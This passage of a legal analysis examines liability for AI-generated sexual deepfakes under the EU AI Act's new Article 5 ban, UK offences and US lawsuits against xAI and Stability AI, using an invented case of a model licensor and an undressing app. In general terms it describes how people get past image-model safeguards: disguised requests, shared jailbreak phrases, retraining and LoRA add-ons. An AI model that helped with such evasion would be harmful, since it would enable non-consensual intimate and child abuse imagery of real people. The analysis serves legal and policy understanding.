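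A federal court in Florida has let a claim of this kind go forward against a model supplier. After her teenage son's suicide, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI. According to Legal Newsline, the judge held in May 2025 that Garcia had sufficiently argued that Google could be liable as a "component part manufacturer" and for aiding and abetting. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports Google's reply that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any part of it.

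The ruling gives only limited support for suing an ordinary licensor, because the judge had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true and because Google had unusually close ties to the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that Google staff first developed the technology at Google. Google later licensed it back, hired key engineers and supplied cloud services.

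A supplier can also argue that someone else's later crime broke the causal link, which American courts call a superseding cause. The argument fails if the risk of that crime is the reason the supplier's conduct was careless. For example, a hotel whose bedroom doors lack working locks cannot escape liability by blaming the burglar.

This exception matters a great deal in the variant. A should screen requests mainly because some customers will ask for sexual images of real people, so C's request is the risk that A should have guarded against. A could still argue that its licence made B's operator responsible for screening, but a court might well find A careless for relying on that without checking. In the original version, B's alteration and C's decision to publish would almost certainly supersede any fault in how A handled the portrait.

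Courts have disagreed about whether a manufacturer is liable after a customer removes a safeguard. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a teenage worker injured his hand when he put it through the hole. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, because it had sold a safe machine and did not have to design one that customers could not deliberately make unsafe. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio decision that is more favourable to victims, under which "failure to design a product to prevent a foreseeable misuse" can be a defect.

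If a developer publishes a model with safeguards and B's operator strips them out, the New York approach leaves only B's operator liable. In Ohio the woman could still argue that the developer should have made the safeguards harder to remove. The New York ruling depends on the manufacturer having sold the machine with a gate, so it would be much less help to a developer that published a model with no safeguards.

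### Sorting out whose change caused the harm

Under the EU's revised product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as a manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg propose aligning this rule with the AI Act, so that whoever becomes the new provider under the Act also becomes the new manufacturer.

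Supporters of this approach would decide which company caused the harm by comparing the original model with the modified one. Suppose testers send each model the same 1,000 requests to undress a person. If the original complies 3 times and the modified model 940 times, the modification is the cause and the modifier alone should be liable. If the original complies 600 times, both companies contributed, and each may be liable for the whole loss.

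A court could use this test wherever somebody had kept a copy of the original. But the test measures only what the original model does before anyone changes it, so a developer would pass even if it knew that a few hours of retraining would enable the model to make sexual images. The directive also covers only death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, so the woman would have to rely on national tort law for the harm to her privacy and dignity.

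*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), a law journal article by Beatriz Botero Arcila, starts from the American rules on components and proposes a more flexible approach. Botero Arcila, from whom Mozilla (2025) also commissioned a report on the subject, would have courts weigh:

- how much expertise each company had compared with the others;
- at what stage it would have been most efficient to add a safety measure;
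- the context in which the system was in use;
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks;
- how far each company took part in the outcome.

All of these factors favour holding B's operator responsible in the original version. In the variant, several also favour holding A responsible, because A has the expertise and could add a filter that protected people across every app running on its model. The drawback is that companies would not know in advance how a court would balance the factors, whereas under Article 25 they at least know when a duty has moved.

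### Modifiers who are small, foreign or anonymous

The strongest objection to relying on the modifier is practical. According to Williams and colleagues, modifiers range from multinational companies to individuals, and some set out to do harm. Small firms may be unable to afford compliance, or may ignore the rules if they think nobody will enforce them. Anonymous modifiers are as hard to trace as anonymous users.

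Foreign operators raise a similar problem. The Commission's transparency guidelines apply to providers outside the EU that put a system on the EU market, and can also apply when people in the EU use the system's output. This gives regulators authority over the operator of a foreign app but does not help them find the operator or collect a fine.

A rule that released the upstream provider completely would also invite avoidance. A developer could license its model to a company with no assets and let that company make the dangerous change, leaving victims with no one who could pay damages. Avoidance would be just as easy if the law regulated only upstream developers. Williams and colleagues point out that a developer could then set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the rules prohibited.

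Someone who favours holding the modifier responsible can reply that these are reasons to add other defendants, not to excuse B's operator when it can be found. Williams and colleagues take a similar position. They recommend voluntary guidance for both upstream developers and modifiers, and legal duties on upstream developers to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. They would have governments monitor harm from modified models before regulating the modifiers directly.

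If direct regulation became necessary, they suggest applying it only to people who modify an already regulated model. It would cover them only if they deliberately or knowingly made significant changes to the model's safeguards, or had some other reason to think that their modification created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register with an authority and show either that the risk was not unacceptable or that they had dealt with it.

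This would cover someone who knowingly removed the safeguards from a regulated model. But governments have mostly aimed their rules for models at the most capable ones, and less capable image models can also cause serious harm. B's operator could retrain a modest open image model and stay outside the scheme, unless the law covered image generators because of the harm they can do to individuals.

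## The case for making the upstream provider prevent foreseeable misuse

Supporters of placing the main duty on the upstream provider argue that it designed the capability that others abused, earns money from it and can add safeguards once for everyone. Their case does not depend on the provider being easier to find, though it often is. The provider is usually a company with an address and engineers who know how its model works, while the downstream tool's operator may be anonymous, foreign or out of money.

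An image model can undress a woman in a photograph only because of choices its developer made. The developer trained it on nude images and built an editing function that keeps her face recognisable while changing the rest of the picture. The developer could have left out those images or trained the model to refuse such edits. C had no part in these choices and probably does not know about them.

When its model is embedded in another tool, the developer also earns money from abuse. If A charges B's operator €0.03 a picture, it earns the same from a fake nude of a classmate as from a picture of a sofa. As long as other people bear the harm, A has little financial reason to prevent it.

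A single good filter on A's servers would cover every app that runs on its model, and A would pay for it once. Suppose instead that each of 400 apps has its own filter, with a 99% chance that it works. If those chances are independent, the probability that all 400 filters work is 0.99^400, or about 1.8%, but someone who wants an abusive picture needs only one app without a working filter. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply, and in embedded use that is often A.

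Upstream providers can also act before an image exists. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, about one in six of the female members. Only eight of the 50 had manipulated sexual images live on the sites, and some of the others appeared in search listings whose content may never have existed. But 22 members appeared on pages that put their portrait or biography next to links to AI tools for making such images. When only a link to a tool exists, a member has no image to report. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to regulate further upstream, partly because its current rules depend on victims finding the images themselves.

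### What the EU has banned

EU legislators adopted a version of this argument in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added two items to the AI Act's list of banned practices in Article 5. Both have applied since 2 December 2026.

Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The ban applies unless the person has explicitly consented to that particular material. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material and does not require an identifiable child. It exempts people with a legal right to make such material, such as police officers investigating a crime or testers checking a system's safeguards. The IWF, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse images online, found more AI-made ones in the first half of 2026 than in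 all of 2025.

Recital 12 explains the limits of these bans. Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law that judges use to interpret its articles, but they create no duties themselves. A depiction is realistic if it credibly shows the person's face, voice or body, however absurd the setting, so a lifelike nude on the moon counts but a cartoon does not. The ban does not cover pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. An app that puts a real woman in a bikini would therefore usually be legal under Article 5, and many Grok users asked for such images in January 2026.

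### The test for providers

Article 5(1a) limits the ban to two kinds of system. One is a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, including in its advertising, so an operator that promotes its app for undressing people cannot avoid the ban by forbidding that use in the small print. The ban applies to such a system even if it has filters. A tool for making intimate pictures of consenting adults, such as performers who want AI images of themselves, can still be legal, but under recital 12 its provider needs a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown.

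The other kind is a general tool that people can misuse. The ban applies to its provider only if all of these are true:

- the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make the prohibited material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- users can get that outcome without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome and correct misuse that the provider observes or other people report.

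After the Grok scandal, the provider of a general image editor could hardly claim that it did not foresee such requests. Reproducibility is harder to judge because the regulation does not define it. The natural reading is that other people can get the same kind of result by doing the same thing. A phrase that forum members share and that usually works would be enough, but one that got past a filter only once probably would not. On this reading, regulators could prove reproducibility by sending the request themselves a few dozen times.

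The regulation does not define significant technical modification either. Telling the model that the picture is for an anatomy lesson does not modify it, while retraining it on thousands of nudes surely does. A LoRA, a small add-on file that adjusts a model's weights, is harder to classify. Training one takes some skill and computing power, but anyone can load a finished one in a few clicks. The developer of the underlying model might have to plan for popular add-ons if a court looked only at what the user did, but probably not if the court also counted the work of training the add-on. This threshold is separate from the "substantial modification" that makes a company a new provider under Article 25.

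Recital 12 lists safeguards that a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and finished images, restricting what customers may do, detecting abuse, and acting on reports. A provider doesn't have to use all of them, but its measures must be reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art, and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it. The article is stricter, requiring safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material. A provider will prefer the recital, but a regulator can answer that the article is the binding text. Under either standard, a provider that has never tested its filters will struggle to show that they work.

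A provider has to respond if people find a way round its safeguards after release, even if the safeguards were good at launch. Recital 12 suggests that providers that keep effective control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, could also track and report misuse, as far as privacy law allows. For other providers, a reasonable correction depends on how they released the system, and the recital gives open-source release as one example. A company that published its system for download cannot repair copies people already have, so it would presumably have to fix the next version and stop offering the old one.

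This resembles the test for breach in a negligence claim, except that a provider breaks the ban just by offering the unsafe system, even if nobody has yet used it on a real person.

### Deployers, private users and fines

The ban is narrower for deployers, who break it only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A design studio that makes furniture catalogues using an image generator with weak safeguards does not break the ban, even if the generator accidentally produces a nude. A deployer who gets around strong safeguards to make one on purpose breaks it.

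Alexandersson (2026) writes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish digital-rights site, that the ban also makes it illegal for private individuals to create such material. The Act's text does not clearly support this, because its ban on use applies to deployers, and the exemption for personal use probably means that C is not one.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A company with a turnover of €5 billion could therefore be fined up to €350 million. An undressing app that takes in €2 million a year could be fined at most €140,000, which its operator might treat as a running cost. Authorities would hurt such an operator more by ordering the app off the market.

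According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. Under the amended EU rules, the AI Office supervises a system when the same corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, so it would usually deal with a developer's own chatbot. If B's operator built its app on A's model, a national authority would normally deal with the app while the Commission remained responsible for the model, so each regulator might see only part of the chain.

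### Applying the ban to the invented case

In the variant, B's app sends C's photograph and instruction to A's servers. B's operator breaks the ban however good A's filters are, because it is the provider of an app for undressing people. If A's filters are state of the art and B's operator disguises its requests to get past them, A has a good defence. That defence weakens once someone reports B, because A must then correct the misuse, most obviously by closing B's account. If A never screened requests, it would also break the ban, provided that what it supplies to B counts as an AI system.

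The ban in Article 5 might not apply to A, because it covers AI systems and A may supply only a model. Recital 97 of the original AI Act describes a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A could argue that it sells access to a model and that B's operator supplies the system. The woman's lawyers would reply that A's servers also take in requests, run the model and send back finished pictures. That closely resembles the Act's definition of an AI system, which is roughly a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce an output. No court has decided the point, but the woman's side seems to have the better argument, since otherwise a provider could avoid the ban by leaving the website to its customers.

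The answer is much clearer in the original version, where C moves the picture from one tool to the other. A's editor made an ordinary portrait and B's system made the sexual image, so B's operator breaks the ban and A does not. This fits the reasons for placing a duty on A, because they depend on A receiving the abusive request, and here it never did.

When a model has been modified, the position of the company that made the original depends on what it published. The modifier's position is clearer. According to Alexandersson, a developer who fine-tunes an open-weight model such as Stable Diffusion for undressing people, or trains a LoRA add-on for it, counts as a provider. The AI Act's usual exemption for open-source systems does not protect anyone from Article 5. The company behind the original weights can argue that B's operator needed a significant technical modification to get sexual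 images out of the model, and that the company itself only released a model. Alexandersson considers it unclear whether Article 5's ban covers distributing weights on their own.

If the ban does not cover publishing a model's weights, a company's duties could depend on whether it runs the model itself. Suppose that a company trains a model that will undress anyone on request, without modification. If the company runs the model behind its own website, it must add safeguards or face a fine of up to 7% of its turnover. If it only publishes the weights, it may owe nothing under Article 5, although it can no longer refuse requests. This gap could matter a great deal, because much of the material in Cui and colleagues' forum study seems to have come from open-weight models. The Commission could address it in its guidelines on the ban, a draft of which is open for comment until 8 January 2027.

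### Tools that only improve an existing image

Suppose C also puts B's sexual image through an upscaler, a program that enlarges a picture and fills in the missing detail. Enlarging an image from 256 by 256 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024 multiplies the number of pixels by 16, so the upscaler generates most of the pixels in the final picture. The result is sharper, more convincing and probably more hurtful.

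The upscaler's provider may still be outside the ban. Under Article 5(1b), a system does not "manipulate" intimate material if it neither increases the exposure of any intimate parts shown nor alters the nature of any sexual activity shown. Recital 12's examples of such edits are changing the background, adding a heading and adjusting the contrast or brightness. An ordinary upscaler seems similar. A program that removes the blur from a censored nude does not qualify, because it exposes more of the body. Turning a still nude into a video of a sexual act would alter the nature of the activity, but a video in which the person only turns their head might not.

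Read literally, this exception could cover face swaps, the technique behind many early sexual deepfakes. Somebody takes a pornographic video made with the performer's consent and replaces the performer's face with a woman's. The edited video shows the same nudity and the same acts as the original. A court would probably avoid this result by treating the swap as generating new material, since no sexual video of the woman existed before and she now appears fully exposed. The legislators could have made this clearer. In recital 14 they describe the ban as limited to systems used to increase "the level of nudity or explicitness", which slightly helps the face-swap provider.

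The exception applies only to point (ba), so an upscaler's provider cannot rely on the exception for child sexual abuse material. The provider would have to show that its system had adequate safeguards against processing such images.

### The British offences and Minnesota's law

The UK Parliament chose criminal law in its Crime and Policing Act, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The section headed *Purported intimate image generators* makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of purported intimate images, which are fakes that look like real intimate pictures. The government added the offence late, in an amendment tabled on 23 February 2026 (Home Office, 2026).

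"A thing" is a much wider term than "an AI system". It could plausibly include a file of weights or a LoRA, so a British prosecutor may be able to avoid the argument about models and systems. But the maker must have made or supplied the thing for that use. A company with a general image editor and careless filters would therefore be hard to convict, though it could break the EU ban. In both versions of the invented case, B's operator could commit the British offence, but A probably would not.

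A separate offence, under the heading *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, goes further and covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a tool, including one that only facilitates creating the images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

The two offences may not have started at the same time. Kingsley Napley gives 29 June 2026 as the date the Act takes effect, but in August the official text still marked the child abuse offence as prospective, meaning not yet in force. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) announced police guidance on the nudification offence on 15 October, which suggests the government expected officers to be using it by about then.

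Minnesota took a civil route. Before the state's 2026 law on nudify apps, a 2025 senate bill would have forbidden anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service to let people use it to nudify a picture of an identifiable person, with a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. The bill made no exception for companies with good safeguards, so a single picture that got past an excellent filter would have been a violation. This is close to strict liability, and it would suit an app like B, which exists to undress people, much better than a general editor that handles millions of harmless requests.

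### Objections to a duty on providers

Critics can fairly complain that the EU's standard is vague for a rule with such high fines. Suppose a provider receives two million abusive requests a year and its filter stops 99.9% of them. The system still produces 2,000 abusive images. Nobody can say with confidence whether that filter will "reliably prevent" such material, as the article requires. The provider might reasonably claim to have sufficiently reduced the likelihood of it, but the people shown in those images would have good reason to disagree.

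Supporters can reply that courts have long applied standards like "reasonable care", and that a fixed list of filters would soon be out of date. Regulators can also compare a provider with the state of the art. A company whose filter stops 60% of the requests that its competitors' filters stop has an obvious problem. This reply would be stronger if the guidance had come earlier. The Commission published its draft guidelines on the day the ban began to apply, so providers had to judge for themselves what was adequate.

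Over-blocking is a more serious worry, because abusive requests are a small share of what a general tool receives. Suppose a provider handles ten million requests a month involving pictures of people, and 1,000 of them are attempts to undress somebody. A filter that catches 98% of the attempts and wrongly refuses 1% of the other requests would stop 980 abusive images and refuse about 100,000 lawful requests, or roughly a hundred for each abusive image stopped.

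Most of the refused users lose very little, even if the filter refuses a hundred legitimate requests for each abusive image it prevents. If each refusal costs a user €1 in time and annoyance, the filter does about €100 of damage per abusive image prevented, far less than the harm of most such images. The ban is also narrow. Providers may still develop models that can depict nudity, and the ban does not cover nudes of people who do not exist. The argument is weaker when the filter repeatedly refuses the same users, such as artists who work with nudes or clinics that make material about breast cancer. To treat them fairly, a provider would need a way to review refusals, which the ban does not require.

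The hardest objection to answer is that developers of open models cannot recall them, so a duty to correct misuse after release may be impossible to perform. A cautious developer might decide not to publish image models at all. Researchers, small firms and hobbyists would then lose tools they use lawfully, while the few companies able to run large models on their own servers would gain.

Supporters of the duty answer that a developer that cannot fix a mistake later should take more care beforehand, and that the regulation requires only what is reasonable given how the developer releases its system. But a lenient reading of "reasonable" would reward developers for giving up control, since a company that keeps its model on its own servers would have to do much more. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well.

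## Lawsuits against model providers over images made through other companies' apps

The EU has relied on a ban, while in the United States some people shown in sexual deepfakes have sued model providers for damages. On 16 March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers filed a class action (a lawsuit that a few people bring on behalf of everyone in the same position) against xAI in the federal court in San José, California. Their case is the one most like the variant of the invented case in which B's app sends C's request to A's model. No judge or jury has yet decided whether their account is true.

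### What the Tennessee teenagers allege

In Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that in December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user warned one plaintiff, Jane Doe 1, that someone she knew was sharing sexual images of her on the chat platform Discord. According to the complaint, he had used an AI tool to turn ordinary photographs, including one from a school homecoming and one from a yearbook, into sexual pictures and a video, and the same Discord server held images of at least 18 other girls. Police arrested him later that month, and an investigator told Jane Doe 1 that he had traded the files on Telegram for sexual images of other children.

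Huo (2026) reports in *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that the perpetrator used neither the Grok chatbot nor X. Police told the mother of Jane Doe 2 that he had used a phone app that relied on xAI's technology. From this the lawyers argue that xAI's own servers must have produced the pictures. A company that wants to keep its model secret cannot give customers the weights, because they might copy them, so it runs the model itself and sells access. If the lawyers are right, this was a case of embedded use.

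The plaintiffs also allege that xAI took money from apps, many of them abroad, and used them as intermediaries between itself and the victims so that it could "attempt to outsource the liability" for its tool. Their technical account helps their case because, although a licence may have put legal distance between xAI and the perpetrator, xAI could still refuse any request that reached its servers.

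The evidence for the licensing claim is thin so far. The lawyers plead most of it "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but do not yet have direct proof, and they do not name the app. The images also predate the Grok Imagine API, the licensing product that the lawyers describe in most detail. They come from the second half of 2025, and the API came out on 28 January 2026, a month after the arrest. The app may have reached xAI's models some other way, but the lawyers would have to show how.

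They also list precautions they call standard in the industry. Several match the safeguards in recital 12 of the EU regulation, such as cleaning the training data and filtering prompts and finished pictures. The others include paying outside testers to try to break the safeguards before release, comparing pictures with databases of known abuse images, watermarking the output and reporting suspected abuse to the authorities.

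The lawyers allege that xAI used none of the standard methods and instead promoted a "spicy mode" for its image and video generator. They also allege that nobody can build a model that makes sexual images of adults but reliably refuses to make them of children, and that the only safe design therefore refuses both.

"None" is probably too strong, since the lawyers themselves mention xAI's standing instruction to Grok not to create child sexual abuse material. They have a better point about another instruction, published in November 2025, to assume good intent and not to take the words "teenage" or "girl" as a sign that someone was under age. But much of this evidence concerns xAI's own app and its account on X, so the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the access xAI sold to other companies was equally lax.

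xAI has said little in reply. It did not answer NPR's or the Associated Press's questions about the suit. Loller (2026), in *Three Tennessee teenagers are suing Elon Musk's xAI*, quotes only an earlier post by X, which promised "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and described removing material and reporting accounts. The post did not mention companies that license xAI's models.

### Stability AI becomes a defendant

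According to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the lawyers added Stability AI as a defendant in July 2026 and alleged that the app on the Tennessee perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". In March they had made nearly the same allegation about Grok. Their announcement of the change did not make clear whether they still blame Grok for the three teenagers' images. Both allegations could be true, because one app can offer several models. The lawyers added the second model developer four months after suing the first, even though the police had searched the phone and the girls had two law firms. A victim without that help would have little chance of finding out which model made an image.

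If the app ran on downloaded Stable Diffusion weights, the Tennessee part of the suit does not concern embedded use, and the claim against Stability AI depends on choices the company made before release. According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs allege that Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion knowing that its training data included child abuse images, added stronger protections in version 2, and rolled them back when users complained.

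Some independent evidence supports that order of events. According to Michigan Public, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, MIT and elsewhere found that a later Stability AI model produced a higher proportion of sexual images than version 2, and that version 2 was much less popular than the models before and after it. Those findings do not prove why the company changed course. Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety was not a top priority was "categorically wrong" and that it had robust safeguards.

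If the plaintiffs can prove the rollback, they will have unusually good evidence that a safer design was possible, because Stability AI had already released one in version 2. The company can reply that somebody could have retrained version 2 to make sexual images anyway, so keeping the protections would not have saved these girls. The dispute would then be about how many of the people who made such images would have had the skill to retrain the model and taken the trouble to do it.

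The two new plaintiffs have a simpler case against xAI, because the men who made their images allegedly used Grok itself. Jane Doe 4, from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her taken when she was about 11. xAI sent one tip about her to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Lieff Cabraser says that the tip contained only the original, innocent photograph, with no internet address for the user, and that xAI did not respond when investigators asked for more. If so, the plaintiffs can ask why xAI flagged one of the stepfather's requests but allowed thousands of others.

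### Rulings up to December 2026

As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have ruled on the merits of the Tennessee suit. In the other American cases over Grok images, the parties have mostly fought about where and how the cases should proceed.

The closest case is another proposed class action in San José, in which four people are suing xAI over altered pictures. Kim (2026) reports in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* that on 30 July the judge let the plaintiffs keep using pseudonyms because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. xAI, which changed its name to SpaceXAI that month, wants the case moved to Texas. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that three of the plaintiffs used X, whose terms have required lawsuits to be filed in northern Texas since November 2024. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to alter childhood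 images of her, and nobody claims that she used X.

The Tennessee girls are in a similar position to the fourth plaintiff. It is hard to hold victims to a provider's terms if they never agreed to them, and people harmed through another company's app usually haven't. But xAI has also asked the judge in the four plaintiffs' case to pause it while related criminal proceedings continue. The federal trafficking law, which the Tennessee plaintiffs also rely on, requires such a pause when the criminal case arises from the same events and the claimant is the victim in that case. An arrest can therefore delay the victim's claim against the company.

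Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York over images on X that showed her naked as a teenager. According to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*, xAI has asked a Texas court to let its own suit against her proceed, arguing that she broke the terms of service by suing in New York. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation. None of these proceedings has yet settled whether xAI or the person typing the request made the image.

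Government lawyers have had a more obvious target when the downstream tool exists to undress people. In a *Second Amended Complaint* against the operators of popular undressing websites, San Francisco's city attorney alleges that they exploit open-source image models, and quotes one site as offering to let users "see anyone naked". A court can decide that case without asking whether the models' developers did anything wrong.

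### What the plaintiffs must prove against a licensor

The Tennessee lawyers pleaded thirteen claims in March, several of which overlap. The federal claims could bring the most money. Under a statute known as Masha's Law, someone who was the victim of certain abuse-image crimes as a child can sue and collect actual damages or $150,000, plus lawyers' fees. The lawyers estimate that the class has thousands of members, and 2,000 people could claim $300 million without calculating their losses. The federal definition of child pornography includes pictures altered to show an identifiable child in sexual conduct, so xAI could not defend itself on the ground that the images are fake.

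To win these claims, the plaintiffs must show that xAI knowingly produced, distributed or possessed the material. They allege that xAI knew Grok could make such images and that people were using it to do so. xAI will probably reply that general awareness is not knowledge of these particular files, which only its software had handled. Jane Doe 4 has a stronger answer to that argument because of the tip. The same claims fit Stability AI poorly, because a company whose model runs on other people's machines neither stores nor sends out the finished images.

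The trafficking claim has a looser test for knowledge. The plaintiffs can succeed if xAI knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture that it should have known was trafficking. But this still looks like the weakest of the federal claims, because the plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that generating an image of a girl who was not there amounts to a commercial sex act, and that selling access to a model counts as taking part in the venture.

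Under a design-defect claim, the plaintiffs do not have to prove what xAI knew. The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to show that the benefits outweigh the risks. That helps people who have no access to a company's test results. California also lets bystanders sue, which matters because the girls never used the app.

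The judge may decide that Tennessee law applies instead, since the girls live there and the amended complaint includes separate groups of Tennessee victims. Tennessee courts keep the burden of proof on the injured person throughout the case. Under either state's law, the girls would have to connect the licensed model itself to their images.

The plaintiffs' negligence claims depend on what a careful licensor would have done. Besides filtering pictures and closing accounts after bad requests, such a licensor might have checked an app's purpose before selling it access, and sampled the app's traffic.

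The plaintiffs also make a less promising negligence argument, that xAI broke the federal law on reporting suspected child abuse images and that this breach proves carelessness. But that law does not require companies to search for abuse. According to Michigan Public, the national clearing house has complained that many companies' reports lack usable detail because the law did not require it. A report with little detail may therefore have been lawful, and even a detailed one would usually come after somebody had already made the images.

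A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everybody shares. A private person can sue over one only by showing an injury different from the general public's, which the girls should be able to do. Their bigger problem is that courts disagree about whether a manufacturer can create a nuisance through a product it has sold. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million nuisance judgment against the drug maker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the pills once it had sold them. Stability AI can make the same argument about weights that people have downloaded, but xAI could not easily make it about a model running on its own servers.

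### When a court treats software as a product

Product claims reach a jury only if the judge accepts that software can be a product, or that its designer owes the same duties as a product's designer. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the federal appeals court whose rulings bind the San José court considered a speeding-car crash that killed three young men. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which showed the user's current speed on a picture. The parents of two of the victims argued that Snap knew many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles an hour.

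Snap relied on the Section 230 safe harbour. The court rejected that defence because the parents were suing over a feature that Snap had designed, and Snap could have met its duty without altering or removing anything users posted. The court did not decide whether the filter was badly designed, but many later plaintiffs have also described their complaints as being about an app's design.

The Florida judge in the Garcia case ruled similarly in May 2025. Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from Megan Garcia's side, reports that the judge denied almost all of the defendants' requests to dismiss her claims, including those against Google. The judge treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals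 court tested the ruling.

The distinction between a product's design and its content is awkward for people suing over deepfakes. The girls' injury comes from what the pictures show, so xAI could argue that their complaint is about content. Their best reply is to complain about missing safeguards, such as a check on the finished picture before delivery. Leaving out a filter is easy to describe as a design choice, and the girls would not need to argue that Grok expressed a bad idea.

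The same approach has kept the large American litigation over social media addiction going. In 2023, the federal judge in Oakland examined the platforms feature by feature to see which features worked like a product. In February 2026, a judge in Oakland refused to dismiss a Kentucky school district's claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap (Bloomberg Law, *Social Media Giants Lose Last Bid to Avoid Trials With Schools*, 2026). More than 1,000 other districts have filed similar claims. The federal court in San José, however, dismissed a similar suit by Joann Bogard and others against TikTok and YouTube (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint*).

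All of these defendants except Google in the Garcia case offered their own apps to the public. An upstream provider can argue that it sells computing on demand as a service to other businesses, and that the app's operator designed what the perpetrator used. The claim against Google survived, but Google had much closer ties to Character.AI than an ordinary licensor would have. A judge who accepted the service argument could still let the negligence claims continue.

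### Knowledge, causation and free speech

The legal scholars and computer scientists Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley predicted in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that claims against the developers of general models would run into several obstacles. Henderson illustrates these in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) with the example of a terrorist group that turns a chatbot into a recruiting tool. The victims would struggle to prove that the developer knew of that particular use. The developer could argue that the group broke the causal link by getting around its safeguards with elaborate prompts or retraining. The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution might also protect the model's output as speech.

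The law on knowledge has moved in developers' favour wherever a claim treats them as helpers in someone else's wrong, because *Cox* now requires proof of intent in copyright cases. The product rulings leave that requirement in place but let plaintiffs avoid it by suing over design. Snap could not defend itself in *Lemmon* by saying it had not known about that particular drive. The Tennessee plaintiffs seem to have pleaded so many claims partly for this reason. If they cannot prove knowledge, they lose the large statutory damages but can keep the design claims.

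The Garcia ruling also weakened the causation obstacle somewhat. Garcia's son took his own life, and courts have often treated suicide as breaking the chain of causation, yet the judge allowed her claims to go forward. The ruling gives plaintiffs some help against a provider that runs its own model and could have foreseen the request, but less against Stability AI. Nobody has yet won a ruling that a developer must pay for what someone did with a retrained copy, and Henderson's example of an actor who removes safeguards by fine-tuning fits Stability AI's situation well.

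The free speech obstacle has shrunk the most, at least for pictures of children. The Garcia judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's words were speech. Abuse images of real children have no First Amendment protection, and the Tennessee lawyers cite three federal appeals courts that reached the same conclusion about innocent photographs altered to look sexual. The law is less certain for adults like the woman in the invented case. But several state supreme courts have upheld laws against publishing real intimate pictures without consent, and a court could extend their reasoning about privacy to realistic fakes.

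OpenAI is testing the First Amendment defence in a case about text. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a widow who says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University has asked a federal court to reject the defence. A ruling for OpenAI might not help an image provider much, because advice in words is far closer to the centre of what the First Amendment protects than a fake nude of a named teenager is.

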